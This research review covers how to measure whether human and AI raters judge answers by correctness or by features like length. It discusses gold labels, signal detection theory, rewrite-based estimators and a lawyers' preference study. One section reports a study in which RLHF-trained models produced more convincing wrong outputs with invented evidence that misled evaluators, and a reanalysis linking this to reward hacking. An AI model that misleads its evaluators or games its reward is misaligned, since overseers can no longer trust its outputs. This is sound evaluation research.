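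Compared with asking for a preference, asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly toward the path with more points (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.685). People asked for a preference already tended to choose the path with better play, so the more specific question could change choices only a little. Similarly, if raters of AI answers already take "prefer" to mean "find more accurate", asking them which answer is correct may change their choices very little.

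In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. Neither reworded question had a significant effect in the intended direction. The researchers hoped that one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", would draw attention to the expected result, but it significantly moved choices toward the path with better decisions. A researcher therefore can't assume that a new question measures what its wording suggests.

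The main experiment had only nine people per question after the researchers excluded 33 of 60 participants for poor understanding or attention. One check removed anyone who preferred a path that hit a sheep over one that didn't, so inclusion depended partly on the kind of reply under study. The statistical test also compared individual choices, even though each person made about 50, which can make chance differences look more convincing.

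The biggest limit here is that the participants were choosing paths, not judging facts. They all knew the rules and could see both paths, so a new question could change which considerations they used. But rewording a question can't give raters knowledge they lack. A rater who wrongly believes that Scott reached the South Pole first will choose the Scott answer as correct however carefully the researcher phrases the question.

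### "How happy would you be?" or correctness first

Hosking and colleagues told their quality raters to imagine they had sent the request themselves and asked how happy they would be with each response. Under that instruction, a rater who knows that Amundsen won the race can still honestly score the Scott answer highly because they enjoyed reading about the expedition.

In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave annotators a much stricter rule. The study tested whether misleading hints led AI models to wrong answers, and the annotators checked whether the automatic scoring was sound. They compared two anonymous responses and had to put correctness first. They could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the responses were tied in correctness and in how they handled the hint. Choosing the Scott answer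 over the Amundsen answer would break this rule, even if the annotator enjoyed it more.

The wording therefore changes what a discordant choice means. When researchers ask about happiness, such a choice may show that the rater likes something other than accuracy. When they tell raters to put correctness first, the same choice suggests that the rater misunderstood the rule, ignored it or made a mistake. The approval-judgment gap should be smaller under the correctness-first rule, but that wouldn't mean raters had stopped liking long or confident answers.

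In 1,500 comparisons, the annotators' labels agreed with the automatic scorer 94.9% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how much the wording helped, because annotators also saw the reference answer and no other group was given a different instruction. To measure the effect of the wording, a researcher would need to assign raters at random to the two instructions and give both groups the same answers, reply format and access to sources.

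Rewording a question sometimes changes the standard raters are asked to apply. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but not "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?", because the longer question adds a criterion. Researchers can use equivalent questions as a baseline for how much phrasing alone changes the results. If two equivalent preference questions produce results 5 points apart, a 6-point difference between preference and correctness would be weak evidence of a real gap.

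### Whether there is a preference to measure

Ghafouri and colleagues make the more basic objection that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question and the answer bring to mind, so many labels don't record a preference they already had. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's replies to the same political questions changed so much over time that many seemed to have no stable opinion.

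In one of their examples from the PRISM dataset, a person scored an identical reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another person gave scores of 89 and 15 to the same accurate answer about burying a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure-hunting game. The researchers examined 44 repeated ratings of this kind and classified 25 as reflecting no plausible preference and 14 as reflecting preferences constructed on the spot. They selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the proportions don't apply to ratings in general.

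Their most striking figure comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. A panel's verdict can therefore depend heavily on who is on it, but this doesn't show that 18.6% of the labels are meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who sensibly rated a mild request about self-harm at 20 and a dangerous one at 90 could therefore count as inconsistent.

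The more consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Using only their ratings would push some requests from just below the cutoff of 50 to just above it. In simulations with panels of five, the verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half took part, but also for 11 when only the less consistent half did. These results are for harm, and the study doesn't report a comparable figure for correctness.

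One reply to the argument is that a well-specified question can be informative even if people form their answer on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this. They expect ratings to work reasonably well when raters understand the question in the same way, have stable views and can express them without the form distorting them. They recommend concrete criteria such as "accurate" and "complete" instead of "high quality". When a study needs an overall judgment, they suggest telling raters how to weigh the criteria, for example by putting accuracy before fluency.

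The reply is particularly strong for questions of fact. A rater may have no opinion about who reached the South Pole first until someone asks, but they can look it up and form a good judgment in a minute. Researchers can also compare that judgment with a gold label, which they can't do for a preference. Even an unstable preference may be useful if it consistently favors one answer over many trials. A person who chooses the same answer in 75% of repetitions has a weak preference that researchers can measure.

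Even when a question is specific, other qualities of an answer can influence raters' judgments, as the mismatched answers showed. Repeating the question will not reveal every problem either, because two raters who define "correct" differently can each reply consistently and still disagree about an answer like the Euro 2024 one. To detect such differences, researchers have to ask raters how they understood the question, or state the standard and check whether the replies change.

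## Comparing ratings with verified answers

Raters can agree with one another and give the same rating every time, yet still be wrong. Researchers measure how often raters are wrong by comparing their ratings with gold labels. Every method of making gold labels produces some mistakes, which can look like rater errors.

### How researchers make gold labels

The cheapest way to verify answers is with an answer key. A program extracts the final answer from a response and checks whether it matches the key, but it may reject a correct answer because of its format. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI judges, ran into this problem, so it used a second model to check the responses and dropped any on which the model and the program disagreed. Otherwise, a judge could have identified some of the "wrong" answers by their formatting. Checking only the final answer also gives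 full credit to a response that reaches it by faulty reasoning.

Researchers can check computer code by running tests. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each and counted a program as correct only if it passed them all. Even this many tests may miss the inputs on which a program fails. In one case, a wrong program passed all four tests a human evaluator had written for it, but only 26.8% of the full set.

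Experts can check answers to questions that have no simple answer key, but this is slow. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 business questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. Three annotators then marked each of 1,200 AI responses, including some to mathematics and reasoning questions, as correct, incorrect or "not sure". All three gave the same definite verdict on 54% of the responses. The researchers excluded the 14% on which annotators reached no consensus or mostly chose "not sure". The remaining labels are more reliable, but the remaining responses are probably easier to judge, so a study that uses them may underestimate how often raters make mistakes.

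Experts must also agree on what counts as an error. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, labeled problems in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. Chance-corrected agreement between two of the researchers was only 0.45 at first, but rose to 0.83 after several rounds of discussion and changes to their definitions.

Finally, a researcher can plant an error, for example by changing "December 1911" to "December 1912" in the short answer about Amundsen. The researcher then knows what is wrong, and the rest of the answer stays the same. The label is still unreliable if the original contained another mistake, and the edit may leave a contradiction that reveals the error. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than those models make themselves.

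Krumdick and colleagues put errors in reference answers to see how AI judges would use those answers. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' agreement with the experts was 0.69 with a correct reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with an incorrect one.

### Preference, judgment and gold label together

Suppose a rater sees 100 pairs of answers, each with exactly one correct answer, and records which answer they prefer and which they think is correct. A researcher checks both choices against gold labels and finds that the rater preferred the wrong answer in 30 pairs and misjudged which one was correct in 25. These totals don't show how many pairs are in both groups, so the rater could have been mistaken about the facts in anywhere from 0 to 25 of the 30 pairs.

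With the rater's preference, the rater's correctness judgment and the gold label for each pair, the researcher can count the cases directly. Of the 30 pairs in which the rater preferred the wrong answer, the rater might have believed that answer was correct in 18, which would be factual mistakes. In the other 12, the rater identified the right answer but cared more about something else. The other 7 judgment errors would come from pairs in which the rater preferred the right answer but believed it was wrong. Comparing only preferences with gold labels would miss these errors.

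Kabir and colleagues collected all three records from 12 programmers. Each participant had 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. For each question, they read an answer from ChatGPT and one from a human, in random order. They rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5, along with other qualities, and then said which answer they preferred. They could search the web and run code, but not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. The researchers had labeled five of ChatGPT's eight answers incorrect.

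The participants rated 56 pairs. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They also failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time.

The 77% figure partly reflects the choice of questions. If each question came up equally often, ChatGPT's answer was wrong in 62.5% of the pairs, so people who ignored correctness entirely would have produced a figure of about 62.5%. One or two unusually appealing wrong answers could account for the difference between that and 77%.

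The 35% and the 39% are separate totals, so they don't show how often someone preferred a wrong answer after noticing the error. The interviews suggest that many participants believed the wrong answers they preferred. Ten of the 12 named correctness as a main reason for their preferences, and seven said that logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had led them to believe wrong answers. Still, people may not know why they chose an answer, and rating correctness first may have made their preferences match those ratings more closely. The study used the free version of ChatGPT from 2023, so its error rates are mainly of historical interest.

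### Sensitivity and criterion

A rater may accept a wrong answer because they can't tell it from a right one, or because they are quick to call any answer right. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Sensitivity* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The *criterion* reflects how readily the rater calls an answer right.

To estimate them, a researcher needs the hit rate, which is the share of right answers that the rater calls right, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the rater calls right:

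sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A d′ of 0 means the rater can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means the rater leans toward calling answers right, and a positive c means the rater leans toward calling them wrong.

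Suppose three raters each judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

| Rater | Right answers called right | Wrong answers called right | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 50 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Strict | 50 | 10 | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Balanced | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |

All three raters are accurate 70% of the time, but the lenient rater accepts five times as many wrong answers as the strict one. The balanced rater has lower sensitivity (d′) than the other two, despite having the same accuracy. These calculations assume that a rater's impressions of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If they don't, d′ can change with the criterion even when the rater's ability stays the same.

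One person can also apply different criteria to different kinds of answer, for example by judging long answers like the lenient rater and short answers like the strict one. If half the answers of each length are right, this person would be 70% accurate on both lengths but would call 70% of the long answers right and only 30% of the short ones. A researcher who compared only accuracy would conclude that length made no difference.

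By the same reasoning, a net judgment error in pairs isn't always a bias. In the earlier example with 100 pairs, the long answer was correct in 40 and the short answer in 60, and the rater's net error was 10 points toward length. A rater with no length bias who made mistakes in 25% of each group would wrongly choose the short answer 10 times and the long answer 15 times, a net error of 5 points toward length. This happens only because short answers are correct more often, which gives the rater more chances to choose a long one by mistake. Researchers can avoid this by making each type of answer correct in half of the pairs.

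### Evaluators' errors before and after training

Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They used gold labels and compared people's judgments of the model's outputs before and after training. Their "human approval" measure records judged correctness, because they asked people whether an output was correct, not whether they liked it.

For the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a question about a passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than most people can read in that time. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators stated their confidence that the output was correct. The researchers counted anything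 above 50% as a judgment that it was correct and anything else, including "unsure", as a rejection.

In all three versions of the experiment, the false-alarm rate rose on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Answers that a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes scored highly | 46.7% | 70.2% |
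| Reading | Arguments that a model of human evaluations scored highly | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Programs that passed the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Only the first version used ordinary preferences. The programming version used no human ratings in training, though its two simple tests resembled the checks evaluators tended to run.

The false-alarm rate rose in the programming task, and a rough check of the published totals suggests that evaluators had become worse at telling the model's right programs from its wrong ones, not simply more lenient. After training, they judged outputs correct 14.3 points more often, and their error rate rose by 14.4 points, from 31.3% to 45.7%. Actual correctness hardly changed. If we treat it as constant, acceptances of wrong programs must have risen by about 14 points as a share of all programs, while rejections of right programs stayed about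 the same. A general shift toward leniency would also have led evaluators to accept more of the right programs.

In the second reading version, the same calculation suggests that evaluators accepted more wrong answers (about 11 points) and rejected more right ones (about 5 points). They were judging different outputs, in which the arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent and the invented evidence more convincing, so these increases don't mean that the evaluators had become less skilled.

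A later reanalysis casts doubt on the cause. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that, in their view, made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. After fixing the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The false-alarm rates still show how people judged those particular outputs, but they are weak evidence about what properly implemented RLHF does.

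### Pairs with one correct answer

Researchers can test how well a rater tells right answers from wrong ones by using pairs with exactly one correct answer. If the correct answers also tended to be longer, a rater could do well by picking the longer one. Tan and colleagues reduced this problem in their set of 350 pairs by taking both answers from the same model. GPT-4o answered difficult exam, logic, mathematics and programming questions several times each, and the researchers kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer. The correct answers averaged 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561.

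The equal averages mean that length offered little overall help, but the two answers in a pair could still differ in length. A judge that favored long answers would gain on some pairs and lose on others, so the total score can't show how strongly length affects a judge. Measuring that would require comparing the judge's scores on pairs where the correct answer is longer with its scores on pairs where it is shorter.

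Tan and colleagues tested AI judges, not people. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and scored a point only if it chose the correct answer both times or chose it once and called a tie once. Under this rule, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 0%, and one that guessed at random each time would score about 25%. A score below the researchers' 50% baseline can therefore reflect inconsistency as well as difficulty telling correct answers from incorrect ones. JudgeLM-7B, for example, scored 25% and gave inconsistent verdicts on about 60% of the pairs.

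GPT-4o scored 57% with a detailed prompt, and OpenAI's o3-mini had the best score, 81%. Newer models have since overtaken both, but the study also found a selection effect that doesn't depend on how new a model is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on pairs written by GPT-4o but only 45% on pairs of its own answers. A question enters the set only if the model that writes the answers sometimes gets it wrong, so the set is especially hard for that model. Similarly, if a researcher keeps only the pairs on which people disagree, human raters will probably make more mistakes than they would on ordinary answers.

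### Pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong

When two answers are both right or both wrong, correctness gives a rater no reason to favor either, so if raters still choose one type more often, something else must be influencing them. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, studied such pairs, again with AI judges. They collected answers to questions from five benchmarks and asked each judge which of two answers it was more confident was correct. The replies were therefore correctness judgments, although the paper calls them preferences. In about 58% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong.

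Remeli and Hardt suspected that repetition affected these choices. Some models fail to stop after their final answer and repeat a sentence or the whole question and answer. To test whether this caused judges to reject an answer, the researchers added three repetitions of the question and answer to one answer in each of 500 pairs. The judge, OpenAI's o3, originally chose answer A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when the repetition was in A and rose to 81% when it was in B, a difference of 52 points.

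On pairs with one correct answer, the difference was only 7 points, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 21 points in the same direction to 6 in the other. The judge seems to have relied mainly on correctness when it could, though the interval is also consistent with a moderate effect of repetition. A study that included only such pairs could easily miss an influence that is strong on other pairs.

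Whether two answers count as equally correct depends on the researcher's definition. Two answers can reach the same correct result with reasoning of very different quality, and one wrong answer can be closer to the truth than another. Even when two answers counted as equally correct, the one from the model that was more accurate overall tended to win. Repetition was also more common in wrong answers, so a judge that couldn't decide on the facts could sensibly prefer the less repetitive answer. In the experiment, however, the researchers had added the repetition themselves, so it wasn't evidence about correctness.

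Such influences may do little harm to a ranking of models. On four of the five benchmarks, Remeli and Hardt's rankings from a small AI judge's paired comparisons ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently from rankings by accuracy. A judge can make many mistakes about individual answers and still rank the models well if those mistakes don't consistently favor weaker models. But the ranking doesn't show how accurate any model is, and these results don't show whether human votes would rank models as well.

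### When a model sets the standard

Because experts are slow and expensive, researchers often have an AI model write the reference answers or score correctness. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. They also had GPT-4o judge pairs of answers to questions it couldn't answer correctly. Its agreement with experts was 0.86 with a human-written reference, but only 0.16 with its own answer as the reference. Without a human-written reference, the AI judges agreed closely with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves. People may also need the most help with the questions the judges couldn't answer.

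Even when a model grades answers against a human-checked reference, its scores may measure something other than correctness. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studied when an AI assistant should ask what a user means before answering. GPT-4o-mini scored the final answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with reference answers. The score is called "AnswerCorrectness", but it also covers relevance and rewards correct extra detail.

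To check the score, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues showed people pairs of answers along with what the user had meant, and asked which answer was better. People called the answers equally good in 39 of 96 comparisons. In the other 57, they preferred the higher-scoring answer 41 times (72%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). The researchers take this as evidence that the score tracks a kind of answer quality that people recognize.

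People's preferences matched the model's scores in 41 of 57 comparisons (72%), but this doesn't show how often people preferred the correct answer. In the 16 mismatches, the person may have misjudged the facts, knowingly preferred the less correct answer, or been right while the model's score was wrong. The matches are also hard to interpret, because people and the model may both have favored fuller answers.

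The scoring rules make this plausible. They don't penalize an answer for its length or for covering meanings the user didn't intend, as long as it stays on topic and includes the intended one. When the researchers asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from several versions of the film. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that such "shotgun" answers benefit from their rules. If a study of length bias used this score as its gold label, it would count part of the raters' preference for long answers as good judgment. To explain the 16 mismatches, researchers would need to ask the same people which answer they thought was correct, and have an expert check both answers without seeing the model's scores.

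## Changing length while holding content steady

People tend to rate longer answers higher, but longer answers often contain more information. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that length had the strongest association with people's ratings of AI answers. After accounting for the prompt, the model and the answer's position, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. The association was stronger for long prompts and controversial topics, where a good answer may need more words. Researchers can adjust these figures statistically, but only for features they have measured. In an experiment, they change an answer's length themselves and try to keep everything else the same.

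### Making a counterfactual pair

The researcher first decides exactly what should change. For the South Pole question, the short answer could grow in two ways:

- **Original (5 words):** Roald Amundsen, in December 1911.
- **Padded (22 words):** The person who reached the South Pole first was Roald Amundsen, and it was in December of 1911 that he got there.
- **Elaborated (22 words):** Roald Amundsen, in December 1911, traveling with four companions on skis and dog sledges from a base on the Ross Ice Shelf.

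Padding adds words but no claims, while elaboration adds information, in this case about the party's size, transport and base. Raters who prefer the elaborated version to the original may like either its length or the added information. The padded version is a better test of length, but it is clumsier than the original, so raters may reject it for its style.

A language model can lengthen a response, but what it adds depends on the instruction. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward models, gives an instruction to make a solution at least two to three times longer, with more explanation and context, while keeping the same answer. The longer version therefore elaborates on the original solution.

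The researcher then checks that changing the length left the original facts intact. Someone who doesn't know what the study is testing can list the claims in each version and compare the lists. The lists should match for a padded pair, while for an elaborated pair every added claim should be true. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, and one wrong detail, such as giving Amundsen five companions, could make one version less correct than the other.

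Finally, the researcher checks that people notice the difference in length, ideally by asking a separate group which version is longer, since asking the main raters would reveal the study's purpose. If people can't see the difference, we learn little from finding that length had no effect. The same group can say which version contains more information. Some may choose the padded one even if the pair is sound, because mistaking words for information may be one of the ways length sways people. The researcher should therefore use the lists of claims to decide whether the content changed.

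### What the extra words contain

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose that the perceived quality of an answer has two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities they define as independent of length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They measure information mass with conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much information the answer carries given the question.

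In one experiment, GPT-4 compared altered versions of its answers with its ordinary ones. Answers repeated three times, which made them longer without adding information, won less than half of their comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost heavily. Answers written to be thorough won more often than ordinary ones, and concise answers won less often. GPT-4 therefore seems to have favored the extra information over the extra words.

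The researchers also recruited 25 people with expertise in language models, who preferred the thorough answers to the ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, but the concise answers only 10.8% of the time. The reported human results don't include the repeated or padded answers, so they don't show whether people valued the elaboration or just the greater length.

The boundary between the two parts is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Repeating an answer changes only its length, yet Hu and colleagues attribute the repeated answer's losses to lower desirability, because repetition makes an answer less consistent. Repetition may also hide a preference for length. A rater might give a long answer credit for looking thorough but take off more for the repetition, and so appear to have no length bias.

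Researchers can learn more by adding several kinds of text to the same answer. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) describes three: irrelevant text from answers to other questions, text that repeats what the answer already contains, and new relevant text from other answers to the same question. The study used them to check an automatic score, which rose much more for new relevant text than for the other two. If human raters judged equally long answers, the difference between their ratings for repetition and for new relevant text would show how much they value information. Irrelevant text is less useful for measuring a preference for length, since raters have good reason to penalize it.

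Extra material can also affect correctness judgments. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, even though the longer explanations contained additional information. In signal detection terms, the added length shifted the criterion without changing sensitivity.

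### Rewriting the rewrite

Language models often change more of a text than they are asked to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whichever feature they wanted it to change. Comparing an original with its rewrite then mixes the effect of length with the effect of tidier writing.

One solution is to rewrite the answer twice, first making it longer and then shortening it again. In one example, a reward model gave a mostly lowercase answer about the history of first-person shooter games a score of 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, the result still scored 0.147. Most of the increase remained after the shortening, so it probably came from tidier writing rather than length, although the final version may also have been longer than the original.

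RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, compares the two rewrites and leaves the original out:

short original: effect = score(lengthened) − score(lengthened, then shortened)

long original: effect = score(shortened, then lengthened) − score(shortened)

Averaging these differences gives the estimated effect of length. In the example, the difference is 0.155 − 0.147 = 0.008, compared with 0.038 for the single rewrite. Reber and colleagues publish the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from this experiment. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by an average of 0.019. With two rewrites, the average falls to 0.002, and the longer version scores lower in three. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much the estimated effect can depend on which versions are compared.

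The researchers also tested the method on a feature that should have no effect. They added typos to movie reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much starting with a vowel changed a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowered the score by 2 points. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6, so RATE correctly estimated an effect of zero. Across the full set, the single-rewrite error grew as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

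One of RATE's two assumptions is that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Typo correction satisfies this, but a change in information may not, because a model tends to add details when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. In one published example, a writer recalls leaving the website Digg when it collapsed. When GPT-4o shortened the text and then lengthened it again, it added that the move was "quite a journey". RATE can't cancel additions that appear only in the long versions, so it doesn't separate padding from elaboration.

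Other evidence suggests that some rewriting methods are better at adding a feature than removing one. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini graded rewrites from 1 to 10. Simple rewrites averaged 9.38 when they added a feature but 7.97 when they removed one. A more guided method nearly closed the gap, averaging 9.60 and 9.32. These grades come from a model and cover features in general, so they don't show how large the gap is for length.

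The other assumption is that unintended changes shift the scores of long and short answers by the same amount. If raters forgive clumsy wording in one sentence but not in three paragraphs, tidying the writing would help long answers more. Comparing a long and a short answer would then give a different length effect when both are tidy than when both are untidy.

Reber and colleagues measured reward models, which can score each text separately. To use the method with people, a researcher can show raters the two rewrites as a pair, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Both rewrites need fact-checking, because an error introduced in the first can carry over into the second.

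### Lawyers' preferences and rubric scores

It is hard to change the length of a long, complex answer without changing its quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *JudgmentBench*, a study of legal work. They took 30 tasks, such as drafting a client email or finding weaknesses in a motion, from a benchmark made by the legal AI company Harvey. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers at each of three levels, labeled excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions differed only in the level requested for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance.

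These levels record what the researchers asked for, not whether the law in each answer was correct, so they aren't gold labels. As a check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare adjacent levels. It preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good answer to the intermediate one in 67. Other ways of creating the levels produced agreement of up to 90%, but the researchers wanted comparisons that weren't trivially easy.

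Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience evaluated the answers. For some tasks, they chose the better answer in each pair, with no ties allowed. For others, they scored each answer against a rubric, a list of specific points that earn or lose marks. The study collected 1,530 preferences and 1,539 rubric scores.

The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons, while the rubric scores favored it in only 54.2%, counting ties as half. The difference was 12.7 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6). Preferences also took less time, with a median of 1.9 minutes per evaluation compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring. The rubric result was weak partly because two answers from different levels earned the same marks on about three-quarters of the individual positive criteria.

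The advantage looked much larger when the researchers combined all the lawyers' judgments on each task. The average correlation with the intended order was then 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics. Each pair of levels received between 11 and 23 votes per task, so combining the votes can produce a nearly correct ranking even if individual lawyers are right only two-thirds of the time.

However, the higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones and 1.38 times as long as good ones. The lawyers didn't always choose the longer answer, or they would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. But when they chose the higher-level answer, it is impossible to tell from the data whether they were responding to its quality or its length.

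### Reversing which answer is longer

Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer in each pair stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new answer at the lower level that was longer than the excellent one. Its target length was twice the excellent answer's word count minus the lower answer's original count. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the lower one 1,000, the new version would have about 1,800, so the excellent answer would go from 400 words longer to about 400 words shorter.

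| Comparison | Pairs | Excellent wins before | Excellent wins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent answers' win rate fell by 26.7 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 41.1). Their win rate in the second comparisons was between the roughly 70% expected if length had no influence and the 29.7% (100% minus the original 70.3%) expected if length were the only influence and worked equally in both directions.

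The researchers used a simple model to divide the original advantage. L is the part associated with length, and Q is everything else that favored the excellent answer. Reversing the length order changes the sign of L and leaves Q alone:

p(before) = 0.5 + Q + L

p(after) = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes Q, and adding them removes L:

L = (70.3 − 43.7) / 2 = 13.3 points

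Q = (70.3 + 43.7) / 2 − 50 = 7.0 points

The excellent answers originally beat an even split by 20.3 points, and length accounts for about 66% of that advantage under this model. With lengths balanced, they would win about 57% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 5.7 to 20.5 points for L and 0.7 to 13.2 for Q. They account for differences between the 12 lawyers but not for similarities between judgments of the same task, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

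This makes the lawyers' advantage over the rubrics harder to interpret. The estimated 57% for length-balanced preferences is close to the rubrics' 54.2%. But the two figures come from different sets of comparisons, and nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so we don't know whether preferences would still do better if length favored neither level.

### Testing the symmetry assumption

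The model assumes that being longer helped the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter later hurt it. If the two effects differ, there are three unknowns and only two equations, so we can conclude only that the two effects add up to 26.7 points. The split then depends on how large the later penalty was relative to the original benefit.

| Later penalty for being shorter | Original benefit of length | Remaining advantage (Q) |
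|---|---|---|
| Half the original benefit | 17.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Equal to it | 13.3 points | 7.0 points |
| Twice the original benefit | 8.9 points | 11.4 points |

The penalty may be smaller, because the reversal kept the gap in words the same but changed the ratio. An excellent answer of 2,000 words is twice as long as an intermediate one of 1,000, but the 3,000-word replacement is only 1.5 times as long as the excellent answer. If lawyers respond to ratios, the second difference will seem smaller to them. If the effect is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, the typical lengths in the study give about 16 points for length and 4 for everything else. The human results of Hu and colleagues also suggest that extra length matters less as answers grow. Concise answers fell 39 points below an even split against ordinary ones, while thorough answers rose only 12 points above it,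 although the amount of information changed too.

The assumption that Q stays the same is just as important. An intermediate answer that grows from 1,000 words to 3,000 probably contains more useful analysis. If the new material was worth 5 points on its merits, the estimate for length would fall from 13.3 points to 10.8, and Q would rise from 7.0 to 9.5. If the model instead added repetition that irritated the lawyers, the true effect of length would be larger than 13.3.

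Yang and colleagues warn against treating L as pure length bias. In legal work, a longer answer may cover more exceptions and competing interpretations, which lawyers have good reason to value. L therefore combines any preference for length itself with the value of what the extra words say.

By the logic of RATE, the design has another weakness, because it compared a new lower-level answer with the original excellent one. If asking for a specific word count changed the new answer's organization or style, that would also affect the result. A control group could judge the excellent answer against a lower-level answer rewritten at its original length. Any change in the win rate would come from the rewriting, and researchers could subtract it from the fall they saw when the lengths were reversed.

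### Why a larger gap made little difference

The original comparisons show no clear trend as the gap in length grows, though we might expect a larger gap to have a larger effect if length influenced the lawyers so strongly.

| Difference in length | Higher-level answer preferred |
|---|---|
| 3–337 words | 64.0% |
| 337–595 words | 67.1% |
| 596–961 words | 70.7% |
| 962–3,171 words | 65.7% |

A statistical test found no reliable relationship between the size of the length gap and the lawyers' choices (p = 0.206). Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have responded more to which answer was longer than to how much longer it was. A lawyer who sees length as a sign of thoroughness may favor the longer document once the difference is noticeable, and another 500 words may have little further effect.

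The two findings also come from different kinds of evidence, because the researchers reversed which answer was longer but didn't assign the sizes of the original length gaps. Large gaps may have been more common on tasks that called for long documents, where the same number of extra words is a smaller proportion of the total. Those tasks may also have been harder to judge.

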